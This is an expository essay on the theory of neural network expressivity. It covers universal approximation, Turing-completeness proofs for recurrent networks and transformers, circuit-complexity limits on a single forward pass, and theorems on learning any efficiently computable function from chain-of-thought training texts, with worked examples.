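Universal approximation is a common property. Polynomials have it, by Weierstrass's theorem, and so do sums of sine and cosine waves and lookup tables with small enough cells. A property that networks share with polynomials and tables cannot explain why networks succeed at tasks where those fail, although Hornik and colleagues wrote that their theorem established that the successes of neural networks were not flukes. Barron's bound and the results on depth come closer to an explanation, because they compare how many terms or units different methods need to approximate the same function.

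Universality in this sense is close to trivial for next-token prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of ten, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible full windows. A table listing the correct next-token probabilities for each window would predict perfectly on all of them. Such a table is impossible to build, and a partial table would be useless for any window it didn't include.

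Hornik and colleagues prove that a network can act as a lookup table, since n hidden units are enough to reproduce any n examples exactly. Matching those examples doesn't constrain the network's output on other inputs, which is usually what people care about. Researchers who train a network have only examples, and the theorem provides no method for finding good weights from them. Leshno and colleagues say explicitly that their paper is not about learning. Even when a small network for a function exists, finding it from examples can be computationally hard.

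Hornik and colleagues conclude that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units or a target that the input does not determine. This is correct, but it is compatible with nearly all of the sceptics' complaints. For instance, LeCun's argument about what text leaves out concerns which function a model can learn from its data, and the theorem takes the function as given.

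The theorem refutes the claim that neural networks cannot represent some particular continuous function on a bounded region. That claim was worth refuting after Minsky and Papert, and people still make versions of it.

Universal approximation does not refute the argument from fixed computation. Suppose again that a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists twenty swaps. There are ten possible swaps at each step, so a table would need 10²⁰ rows, but a network can follow the ball with twenty small subnetworks, one for each swap in the list. A list of ten thousand swaps would need ten thousand subnetworks in a row, and this network has only twenty. A suitable network exists for each list length, but the sceptic's claim is about a single network with a fixed number of layers.

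A guarantee for inputs of any length would be closer to Turing completeness, and Yun and colleagues point out that neither universal approximation nor Turing completeness implies the other. Theorists usually study transformers as if they could read inputs of any length, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that any real model has a bounded context window. Even with an unlimited window, one forward pass would go through the same number of layers, so a model that has to follow ever longer lists needs a way to run its layers more than once.

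## Turing completeness: running any program by writing out its steps

A network that runs the same layers repeatedly can carry out a computation of any length if it can store its intermediate results. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this for recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs at every step. They published a first version in 1992 and a fuller one, *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, in 1995. Their network, with a fixed number of units and fixed weights, can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine's tape can grow without limit, but the network holds only a fixed quantity of numbers, so they encoded the tape's contents in those numbers.

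### A tape inside a number

The construction starts with a stack, a list that changes only at its top. Siegelmann and Sontag encode the stack as a number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the top of the stack first. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

Each unit of the network computes a weighted sum and clips it, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. This is enough to work the stack:

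top symbol = clip(4q − 2)

add a 0 on top: q/4 + 1/4

add a 1 on top: q/4 + 3/4

remove the top: 4q − 2 × (top symbol) − 1

With q = 55/64, the first formula gives 1.4375, which clips to 1, the correct top symbol. Removing that symbol gives 3.4375 − 3 = 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which represents the remaining stack 0, 1.

Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates a gap between numbers that start with 1, which are below 1/2, and numbers that start with 3, which are at least 3/4. A continuous function can therefore tell them apart. In ordinary binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close, so no continuous function could separate them.

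Two stacks can represent a tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding the rest. Moving the head means taking a symbol off one stack and putting it on the other. Siegelmann and Sontag show that the simulation causes no slowdown and that 886 units are enough for a universal machine.

Storing a stack as a number requires high precision. Every symbol takes two binary digits, so a standard 64-bit number, with 53 significant binary digits, holds about 26 symbols before rounding destroys the bottom of the stack. A tape with a million squares needs a number with two million binary digits. The network stays the same size, but any computer running it would need as much memory as the tape.

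### Keeping the tape in the sequence

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete, and published an extended version of the proof, *Attention is Turing-Complete*, in 2021. Their transformer has one part that reads the input and another that generates one item for each step of the Turing machine. The generated sequence records the computation, and attention can search it, so the tape doesn't have to be encoded in a single number.

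Their proof still assumes exact arithmetic, as Siegelmann and Sontag's did. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, list it among the proofs that set no bound on precision and assume a context window that covers the input and everything generated so far. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, point out further simplifications: the positional encoding for position i contains i, 1/i and 1/i², the attention is non-standard, and the model leaves out layer normalisation. With normalisation, a transformer could not represent an ever-growing number such as i.

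The numbers in this proof, however, are only used to distinguish positions, which takes far fewer digits than encoding a whole tape. Twenty binary digits are enough to number a million positions. Later work therefore often assumes *log precision*, in which the number of digits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence length.

### The limits of one forward pass

Without written steps, a transformer with log precision is much weaker. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Longer inputs may make such a circuit wider, but not deeper.

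Parity is in TC⁰. For eight digits, eight gates can test whether the input contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. A ninth gate adds their outputs with alternating weights of 1 and −1. If there are five 1s, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if there are four, it is 0. For a hundred digits, this construction uses 101 gates, still in two layers.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers after one forward pass. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, proofs of this kind replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit. The hardest operation is averaging many numbers, which requires threshold gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, the full circuit has constant depth.

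*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that use a constant number of digits. They stay within AC⁰, the class for constant-depth circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Parity is outside AC⁰, so these transformers cannot compute it on long enough inputs.

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ resembles the cup game. Given five different objects in a row and a list of swaps, the problem is to decide whether every object ends up where it started. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. (He allowed any rearrangement at each step, but any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps.) If constant-depth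 threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹. Tracking a single ball under five cups is just as hard, because five copies of a circuit that does this, one for each starting cup, would solve the five-object problem. Constant-depth threshold circuits can solve the problem for four or fewer objects.

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The limit on swaps therefore depends on an unproven assumption, unlike the limit on parity.

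The number of layers needed also grows slowly with the length of the list. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes 14 rounds for a list of ten thousand. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use this method to build transformers that handle such tasks in one forward pass, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the longest input. If the conjecture holds, LeCun is right that a fixed number of layers must eventually fail, but a deep network could in principle follow very long lists before failing.

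Li and colleagues tested small transformers on composing rearrangements of five objects. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed near 20 percent accuracy, the same as guessing, while models that wrote out the arrangement after each step solved the task even with few layers. To check whether the written steps helped only by adding information during training, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back. These models also failed. On sums modulo 7, which constant-depth circuits can compute, models with this extra training information did reasonably well with few layers. The difference between the tasks fits the theory, although it comes from small models on synthetic problems.

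### One token for each step

Li and colleagues explain the benefit of writing out steps in terms of circuits. Their transformer generates the value of one gate at a time, looking up the values of that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. Each forward pass computes only one gate, so a fixed number of layers is enough for a circuit of any depth. In an earlier experiment, a model gained nothing from writing a row of dots before its answer. Li and colleagues attribute this to the dots not recording any intermediate results.

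Their positional encodings contain the circuit's description, so each input length needs its own model. Merrill and Sabharwal instead simulate a Turing machine directly. As an example, the machine below reads a three-digit binary number from left to right, flipping every digit, then adds 1 on the way back. This turns a number x from 1 to 7 into 8 − x.

| State | Scans 0 | Scans 1 | Scans blank |
|---|---|---|---|
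| flip | write 1, move right, stay in flip | write 0, move right, stay in flip | leave blank, move left, go to carry |
| carry | write 1, move left, halt | write 0, move left, stay in carry | leave blank, move left, halt |

For each step, the transformer generates one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. On the input 110, which is 6 in binary, it generates six tokens:

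| Step | Square | Symbol scanned | Token generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, from the input | flip, 0, right |
| 2 | 2 | 1, from the input | flip, 0, right |
| 3 | 3 | 0, from the input | flip, 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | blank | carry, blank, left |
| 5 | 3 | 1, from step 3 | carry, 0, left |
| 6 | 2 | 0, from step 2 | halt, 1, left |

The transformer then reads off the latest symbol on each square and writes 010, which is 2.

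No single token contains the whole tape, so at step 5 the transformer has to compute that the head is on square 3 and that step 3 left a 1 there. The position follows from the earlier moves, since three to the right and one to the left put the head two squares to the right of its starting point.

Attention computes averages more easily than sums, which complicates the search. If a move right counts as 1 and a move left as −1, the average move before step 5 is 2/4, or 0.5. Before step 3 it was 2/2, or 1, although the head was on the same square. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a technique they call the *layer-norm hash*. The transformer also computes 1 divided by the number of steps so far and pairs it with the average move, giving (0.5, 0.25) before step 5 and (1, 0.5) before step 3. In both pairs the first number is twice the second, so they become identical when layer normalisation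 rescales them to the same length. Pairs for different squares remain different, so attention can find earlier steps on the same square by comparing the rescaled pairs.

If there are several such steps, an extra term in the attention score favours the most recent. If there are none, a similar comparison finds the symbol in the input. The feed-forward layers then combine that symbol with the state in the last token and look up the rule. This machine has six rules, and another machine would need a different list that is also finite.

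The general theorem covers machines with several tapes. If a machine takes t steps, the transformer generates t tokens and then one more for each output symbol, and its number of layers stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal assume log precision and *hard attention*, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring tokens. They also assume that each token can attend only to earlier tokens, not to itself, and that the model can apply layer normalisation to selected parts of a vector. Real transformers differ on all of these points, though the last two differences are small.

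The rules of the simulated machine are in the weights, but one can put them in the input instead, as with Turing's universal machine, so that the same transformer can run different programs. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer of constant size that computes different functions when only its prompt changes.

### How many steps buy how much

The number of written steps limits what a transformer can compute, much as running time limits an ordinary computer. The table gives results, mostly from Merrill and Sabharwal, for log-precision transformers with an input of n tokens.

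| Written steps | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, including tracking five objects, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time or more than linear memory |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 for n² steps | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

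Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with logarithmically many steps can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with logarithmic working memory. Li and colleagues prove a tighter bound for a simple number format without exponents: the transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, or only those in AC⁰ if its precision is constant.

This is because there are few possible short chains. If each of ten written tokens can take two values, there are 1,024 chains. A circuit can test them all in parallel, checking whether the transformer would have generated each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The circuit's depth stays constant, and its size grows only polynomially. With a thousand written tokens, it would have to test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains.

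The word "exactly" in the last row requires two proofs. The simulation above shows that polynomially many tokens are enough to solve any polynomial-time problem. Conversely, a Turing machine can run the transformer in polynomial time, because there are polynomially many forward passes and each takes polynomial time. Li and colleagues obtain a larger class because they allow a different model for each input length. Their class contains some functions that no Turing machine can compute, such as the earlier example of whether the n-th machine halts.

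These results rebut the argument from fixed computation for models that can write out steps before they answer. A transformer can follow ten thousand swaps by writing ten thousand arrangements. The results do not help with LeCun's shortest round trip, because nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of forward passes through a large transformer probably takes too much computation to be practical.

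Full Turing completeness requires removing the limit on the number of steps, because some computable functions take longer than any polynomial.

### What grows with the input

A Turing machine's rules stay the same however long its input is, and only its tape grows. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer's precision grows as well. Three proofs from 2025 and 2026 have different requirements for what must grow.

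Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, fix the number of weights and their precision, so the context window is the only resource that grows. Their transformer simulates a Post machine, which uses a queue instead of a Turing machine's tape. At each step, the Post machine removes a symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the rear, just as a sliding context window drops its oldest token when the model adds a new one. The queue holds the contents of the simulated tape, and the transformer may have to pass all of them through its window to carry out one Turing machine step. A thousand steps on a tape of a hundred squares could therefore take on the order of 100,000 tokens.

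In return, the window only has to be as long as the tape, however long the machine runs. Li and Wang prove that transformers with a window of a given length can solve the same problems as Turing machines with that much memory, up to a constant factor. This makes a big difference for problems that need little memory but, as far as anyone knows, a great deal of time, such as Sokoban puzzles. Lengthening the window requires changing only the positional encoding, which follows an explicit formula. The proof uses hard attention.

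Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight, in proportion to e raised to its score. On long inputs, the many low-scoring tokens dilute the result. Suppose one token scores 2 points more than each of 1,000 others. Its weight is e²/(e² + 1,000), or less than 1 percent. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) multiplies all scores by the logarithm of the input length. In this example, that raises the weight to 1,000²/(1,000² + 1,000), or 99.9 percent.

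Jiang and colleagues found it hard to recover a Turing machine's head position with softmax attention, so they simulate a counter machine instead. Its memory is a few whole numbers, called counters, and it can add fixed amounts to them and test whether they are zero. Each generated token records one change to the counters, so the transformer can find a counter's value by counting tokens, which softmax attention does well. They prove that counting is enough for inputs made of a single repeated letter. For arbitrary inputs, where letter order matters, the transformer also needs information about the distance between tokens. Without it, the version they study cannot even recognise palindromes.

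A counter machine is Turing-complete because a number can encode a whole tape, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. But a machine that changes its counters by fixed amounts needs about n steps to double a number n, and a tape of fifty binary symbols can encode a number of up to 10¹⁵. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the number of tokens in this proof grows exponentially with the running time of the simulated Turing machine. The proof therefore answers the question of principle about softmax, but it is not a practical way to run programs. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the proof's precision as logarithmic, Brösamle and Eckstein as linear in the simulated running time, and Cui and colleagues as unbounded.

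Brösamle and Eckstein make the network larger for longer time limits so that precision can stay low. Nearly every value in their transformer is −1, 0 or 1. Softmax and rounding introduce small errors, which extra feed-forward layers remove by moving any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number. The transformer stores each position in binary, with one coordinate for each digit, and finds the last visit to a square by a binary search that uses one layer for each digit. Doubling the time limit adds only one digit, so the width and depth grow with the logarithm of the time limit. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

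A model can also regularly write a summary of the simulated machine's tape, state and head position, then continue from the summary alone. The size of this model depends on how much memory the simulated machine may use, not on how long it may run.

| Proof | Attention | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | context window with running time, precision with its logarithm |
| Li and Wang | hard | context window with memory used |
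| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | context window exponentially with running time, score multiplier with the logarithm of the sequence length, and precision (accounts differ) |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | context window with running time, depth and width with the logarithm of the time limit, precision very slightly |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | softmax | context window with memory used, depth and width with the logarithm of the memory limit, precision very slightly |

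To compare the theory with trained models, Brösamle and Eckstein taught small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. A six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on the longer ones. Increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, but adding two layers largely solved the problem. This supports their account of what has to grow more than it supports the log-precision account, although one task cannot show that their account holds in general.

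Summaries had a more striking effect. The solver needs no more memory for hard puzzles than for easy ones, so a model with summaries doesn't have to read a longer context to solve the hard ones. A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles. Each took between one and nine million tokens.

A model can also run its layers more often by repeating them before it writes each token. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) build on Li and Wang's queues and apply the same block of layers L times per token, which divides both the number of tokens and the length of the window by L. Their bounds do not count loading the input into the model's memory. The result shows that a model can do a long computation while writing a short text, because the steps it doesn't write out can take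 place inside the network.

The context window grows in every proof in the table, and some part of the model also grows in most of them. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs describe a family of models rather than a single deployed model.

### Text that is easy to check and hard to continue

The chain rule guarantees that correct next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over texts, but computing those probabilities may be infeasible. Chu-Cheng Lin and colleagues made this precise in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). They consider texts that consist of a logical formula followed by a satisfying assignment, which sets each variable to true or false so that the formula is true.

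Suppose a text gives the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or not z)", followed by the values of x, y and z that make it true, in that order. The first two conditions together require y to be true. The third then requires z to be true, and the fourth requires x to be false, so the text must continue "false, true, true". If the last condition were "(x or not z)", the first value would be "true" instead. Although x comes first in the answer, a predictor has to work out y and z before it can give x.

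Checking a finished text only requires inserting the values and testing each condition, but predicting the first value can be very hard. This formula is small, and efficient methods exist for formulas with two variables in each condition, but nobody knows one for formulas with three. Trying every assignment for 100 variables means testing about 10³⁰. Lin and colleagues prove that no model that computes each next-token probability in polynomial time can get all such texts right, even if its number of weights grows polynomially with the length of the text. The proof relies on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them.

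Intermediate tokens remove part of this difficulty. In the small example, a model could write "y is true, so z is true, so x is false" and then give the values in the required order. Intermediate tokens also help when the next token takes many steps to compute, but at most polynomially many, as with a long list of swaps. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve only polynomial-time problems, so if P ≠ NP, it will still fail on some hard formulas. It could try every assignment in turn, and by Li and Wang's result a modest context window would be enough, but the number of tokens would be astronomical.

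Producing such texts is much easier than completing someone else's. A model can first choose an assignment in tokens that the reader does not see, then write a formula that the assignment satisfies and copy out the assignment. Lin and colleagues discuss models with hidden variables of this kind as an alternative to plain autoregressive models. The finished text makes it look as if the model solved a hard problem, although it never had to search for the answer.

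## Learning any efficiently computable function from worked steps

The proofs that transformers are Turing complete use weights chosen by hand, so they don't show whether training would find those weights. Malach's theorem partly addresses this question. It shows that for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of training texts from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn the function with a feasible amount of data and computation. The texts must include the intermediate steps of the computation as well as the answers. Malach released the paper in 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

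### XOR with one intermediate token

The predictors in the theorem are linear. When the only tokens are 0 and 1, such a predictor is a threshold gate whose inputs are all the earlier tokens. A single threshold gate cannot compute XOR, so a linear predictor cannot learn to continue two digits x₁ and x₂ with their XOR, however many examples it is trained on.

One extra token between the question and the answer lets the predictor use the two-gate circuit for XOR instead. If we write [A] for 1 when A is true and 0 when it is false, the extra token z and the answer y are:

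z = [x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2]

y = [x₁ + x₂ − 2z ≥ 1]

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | z | x₁ + x₂ − 2z | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The training texts are then 0000, 0101, 1001 and 1110. The learner fits one linear predictor to the third digit and another to the fourth. For the fourth digit, it needs weights a, b and c for x₁, x₂ and z, and a threshold t, that give the right answer on all four texts:

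0 < t,  b ≥ t,  a ≥ t,  a + b + c < t

Without z there is no c, and no choice of a, b and t meets all four conditions. Adding z allows a solution with a sufficiently negative c, such as a = b = 1, c = −2, t = 1. Computers can efficiently solve systems of linear inequalities like this one, even with thousands of unknowns.

The predictor gets its extra power from choosing a token, because turning the sum x₁ + x₂ into a 0 or a 1 is nonlinear. Passing on the sum itself would add no power, since a linear function of linear functions is still linear.

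### From one gate to a whole program

In the first half of his proof, which covers learning, Malach treats a text with T generated tokens as T separate learning problems, each with its own predictor. Suppose m(ε, δ) examples are enough to learn any one of these predictors with error at most ε and failure probability at most δ. Then m(ε/T, δ/T) texts are enough to learn the whole sequence.

Errors at different positions at worst add up. With T = 100 positions, if each predictor is wrong on at most 0.01 percent of texts, at most 1 percent of texts contain any mistake. The number of examples needed usually grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error rate, so learning the whole sequence to within 1 percent takes about 100 times as many texts as learning one position to within 1 percent. Each text contains an example for every position, so the same texts can be used to train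 all the predictors.

So far, each predictor receives the correct earlier tokens, as in teacher forcing. If the predictors are right at every position of a text in this setting, they also generate that text correctly from their own outputs. The first token is right, so the second predictor receives the correct input, and so on to the end. The final answer is therefore wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

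The second half of the proof shows that such a chain can compute anything a threshold circuit can. The circuit's gates are ordered so that each comes after the gates that feed into it, and the t-th token is the output of the t-th gate. A linear predictor can produce each token, so a circuit with T gates takes T tokens. The result extends to every polynomial-time computation through the standard conversion of Turing machines into circuits, which Poggio also uses.

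Together, the two halves give a method for learning any efficiently computable function: running its circuit on many random inputs, writing down the output of every gate, and training on the resulting texts. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every such function from texts that contain only inputs and answers.

### Length complexity

Someone has to supply the intermediate tokens, so it is better to need fewer of them. Malach defines the *length complexity* of a class of functions, for a given type of predictor, as the smallest number of generated tokens with which predictors of that type can compute every function in the class. His main example is a version of parity in which only some of the n digits count and the learner is not told which ones.

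Linear predictors need very few tokens for this. Let S be the number of 1s among the digits that count. If S is at most 7, three tokens are enough:

z₁ = [S ≥ 4]

z₂ = [S − 4z₁ ≥ 2]

z₃ = [S − 4z₁ − 2z₂ ≥ 1]

For S = 5, the predictor writes 1, 0, 1, which is 5 in binary. The last binary digit is 1 when the number is odd and 0 when it is even. The XOR calculation above is the two-digit version of this method. Each additional token doubles the range of sums the predictor can write, so seven tokens are enough for 100 digits, and the number of tokens grows with the logarithm of n. Digits that don't count toward S get a weight of 0.

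Malach also considers predictors that can output the parity of any k earlier tokens in one step. They can work through the digits in groups of k, then combine the results in groups of k, and so on. This takes on the order of n/k tokens, and no method can do much better, because each step brings in at most k new digits. A larger k shortens the chain but makes each step harder to learn, since the learner has to find out which tokens belong to the group. For the parity of 100 digits, the numbers are:

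| Largest group (k) | Tokens needed | Possible groups among the 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | about 5,000 |
| 10 | 11 | about 2 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 1 | about 10³⁰ |

A family of learning methods that includes variants of gradient descent must search through these groups, which is slow. If the texts contain no errors, solving linear equations modulo 2 finds the right group quickly, but neural networks do not learn this way.

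This trade-off does not hold in general. Linear predictors need only seven tokens for the same task, fewer than predictors that combine ten digits at a time, and are still easy to learn, so the length of the chain matters less than whether each step suits the predictor.

### The earlier result of Wies and colleagues

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) had already proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a neural network can learn any polynomial-time function from texts that show intermediate results. They studied a recurrent network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the method that most neural network training relies on.

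Their main example is also parity with hidden digits. The text gives the parity of each pair of digits that count, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the answer. If 128 digits count, this takes 127 tokens, compared with eight in Malach's version. Each step must also depend on only a few earlier tokens, because their bound on the amount of training grows exponentially with the number of tokens a step uses. In Malach's proof, a threshold gate can read all the earlier tokens.

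However, the older result is closer to practice in one respect, because its recurrent network uses the same weights at every position, as real language models do, whereas Malach's predictor has different weights for each position. The recurrent network still has to be wider for longer texts.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers about the size of BERT on the parity task. With 32 digits, a transformer trained only on the answers still did no better than chance after more than two million training steps. Transformers trained with the intermediate parities learned the task easily.

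### Experiments with very simple models

In one experiment, Malach trained an almost purely linear next-token predictor on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple words. The model had 162 million weights and a context window of 64 tokens, and training took five and a half hours on one GPU. It often wrote grammatical sentences, but its stories did not always make sense. For example, in one story a girl hears a noise that turns out to be "a nearby tree".

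GPT-4 graded 50 of the linear model's continuations on a scale from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.3 for grammar and 5.2 for plot, which is respectable for such a simple design. A far smaller transformer, listed at 1 million weights, did slightly better, with 6.9 and 5.6. A transformer listed at 33 million weights scored 8.0 and 6.9.

In the other experiment, a network with 775 million weights and no attention layers learned to multiply four-digit numbers. It got 96.9 percent of 1,000 test problems exactly right. Malach lists GPT-3.5 at 1.2 percent and GPT-4 at 5.3 percent, but both models are now outdated. Goat, a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers trained on arithmetic with fewer intermediate steps, also reached 96.9 percent.

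The training texts spelled out much of the calculation. For 1394 × 8618, the text splits each number into its digits times powers of ten, lists the sixteen products of a part of one number with a part of the other, such as 32 for 4 × 8 and 54000 for 90 × 600, and then gives the sum, 12013492. Malach also made each pair of digits with a multiplication sign between them, such as 3×5, a single token, so the network could memorize the multiplication table. The network's main remaining task was to add sixteen numbers without writing down partial sums.

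In the example Malach prints, both GPT models give the product without writing out intermediate steps, so the comparison reflects the value of written steps more than the abilities of the models. The network had also seen three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers during training. The test pairs were new, but none of their numbers had more than four digits.

Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from autoregressive training on good data rather than from a particular architecture. The multiplication result is some evidence for this, especially because a transformer with 70 million weights trained on the same texts got only 72 percent of the digits right, though he notes that a larger transformer might do better. The TinyStories result is evidence against it, because the transformer needed less than a hundredth as many weights.

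### What the texts have to show

The theorem guarantees that suitable training texts exist for each efficiently computable function. In the proof, those texts come from running a linear predictor that already computes the function, so someone must know a procedure before the learner can learn it. Choosing the intermediate steps is the hardest part of the problem, and it is done before training begins. After a feasible number of examples, the learner gives correct answers for nearly all new inputs without access to the original predictor's weights.

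Even a text with many intermediate tokens can be useless to a given predictor if those tokens are poorly chosen. In the XOR example, suppose the token between question and answer is a copy of x₁ instead of z. The fourth digit then depends on ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁ = (a + c)x₁ + bx₂, and no choice of weights produces XOR.

The theorem also assumes that every text follows the same procedure without mistakes, but in writing, people solve the same problem in different ways, skip steps they find obvious and make errors. Malach acknowledges that long records of intermediate steps may be costly or impossible to obtain.

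The separate weights for each position also differ from real language models, and they account for nearly all of the multiplication network's size. Its largest layer has a 128 × 128 block of weights for each pairing of a position with one it can read, including itself. With 307 positions, that makes 47,278 blocks, or about 775 million weights.

A predictor of this kind has to learn the same rule separately at every position. In the tally of words with more than three letters, it would learn how to update the tally after the first word, then learn the same update for the second word, and so on. After training on eight-word sentences, it would have no weights for the ninth word.

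### One predictor for every position

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, call the separate weights the major deficiency of Malach's approach and study a single predictor that produces every token. They prove that the number of texts then need not grow in proportion to T, whereas it must with separate predictors.

The simplest version of their argument counts predictors. If there are N possible predictors, they can compute at most N different functions in T steps, no matter how large T is. This leads to a bound of

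(2/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

on the number of texts needed. For example, a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and ln N is about 11,090. With ε and δ both at 0.01, about 2.2 million texts are enough, whether the computation takes ten steps or ten million.

This bound holds even if the texts contain only questions and answers, but then the learner may have no efficient way to find the right predictor. Joshi and colleagues thus distinguish the benefit of reusing one predictor, which reduces the data needed, from that of showing the intermediate steps, which reduces the computation needed.

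Counting predictors does not work when their weights are real-valued, because there are infinitely many such predictors. For these, Joshi and colleagues' bound with intermediate steps still grew slowly, with the logarithm of T. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reports that Zhiyuan Li has since proved that the best possible bound does not depend on T, though the method used in the proof is far too slow to use in practice.

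Altabaa and colleagues achieve the same bound for binary tokens with a much simpler method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the texts and choose each token by majority vote. Most of the predictors may err somewhere in a long text, but they tend to err at different steps, so the majority can be right throughout. Measured by the number of texts needed, learning to write a long chain of steps is no harder than learning to write a single token.

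### Reading a program off its traces

A program is usually much shorter than the record of everything it does. Joshi and colleagues therefore construct a class of predictors for which the number of texts needed depends only on the length of the program. Each predictor simulates a Turing machine with one token per step, much as Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does. The procedure for reading the tape from the earlier tokens is fixed, so the learner only has to find the machine's table of rules, which it does by copying rules from the texts.

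The machine that turns a three-digit binary number x into 8 − x shows how little data a learner can need. Its run on 110 uses five of its six rules, and the sixth applies only when every digit is 0. From this one run, a learner could fill in those five rules and then get every three-digit input except 000 right. It would also be right on longer inputs that contain a 1, because the rules don't depend on length.

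This learner has a great advantage, though, because it is built to operate a Turing machine and its training texts include the machine's internal state at every step. Joshi and colleagues note that attention is a natural way to implement their predictor, but they do not prove that training an ordinary transformer on such texts would produce the same result, and they leave the learnability of transformers as an open question.

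### A single threshold gate, used again and again

Malach's linear predictors can also use one set of weights for every step, but this is harder to arrange because a reused threshold gate gives each token a weight that depends only on how far back it is. In the XOR calculation, the most recent token is x₂ at the first step, where it needs a weight of 1, and z at the second, where it needs a weight of −2.

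Adding some fixed tokens to the input solves the problem. Suppose the input is written as 1 0 x₁ x₂ 0 and the gate outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least 0. Six weights are then enough for both steps:

| Weight | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | | 1 | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| Second step | 1 | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | 0 | z | x₁ + x₂ − 2z − 1 |

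The first sum gives z and the second gives the XOR.

For larger circuits, such clashes become a serious obstacle. Joshi and colleagues avoid them with a construction that may take up to (s + 2)ᴸ(n + 1) tokens for a circuit with s gates in L layers and n inputs. For the 14-gate circuit that computes the parity of eight digits one pair of gates at a time, this limit is about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

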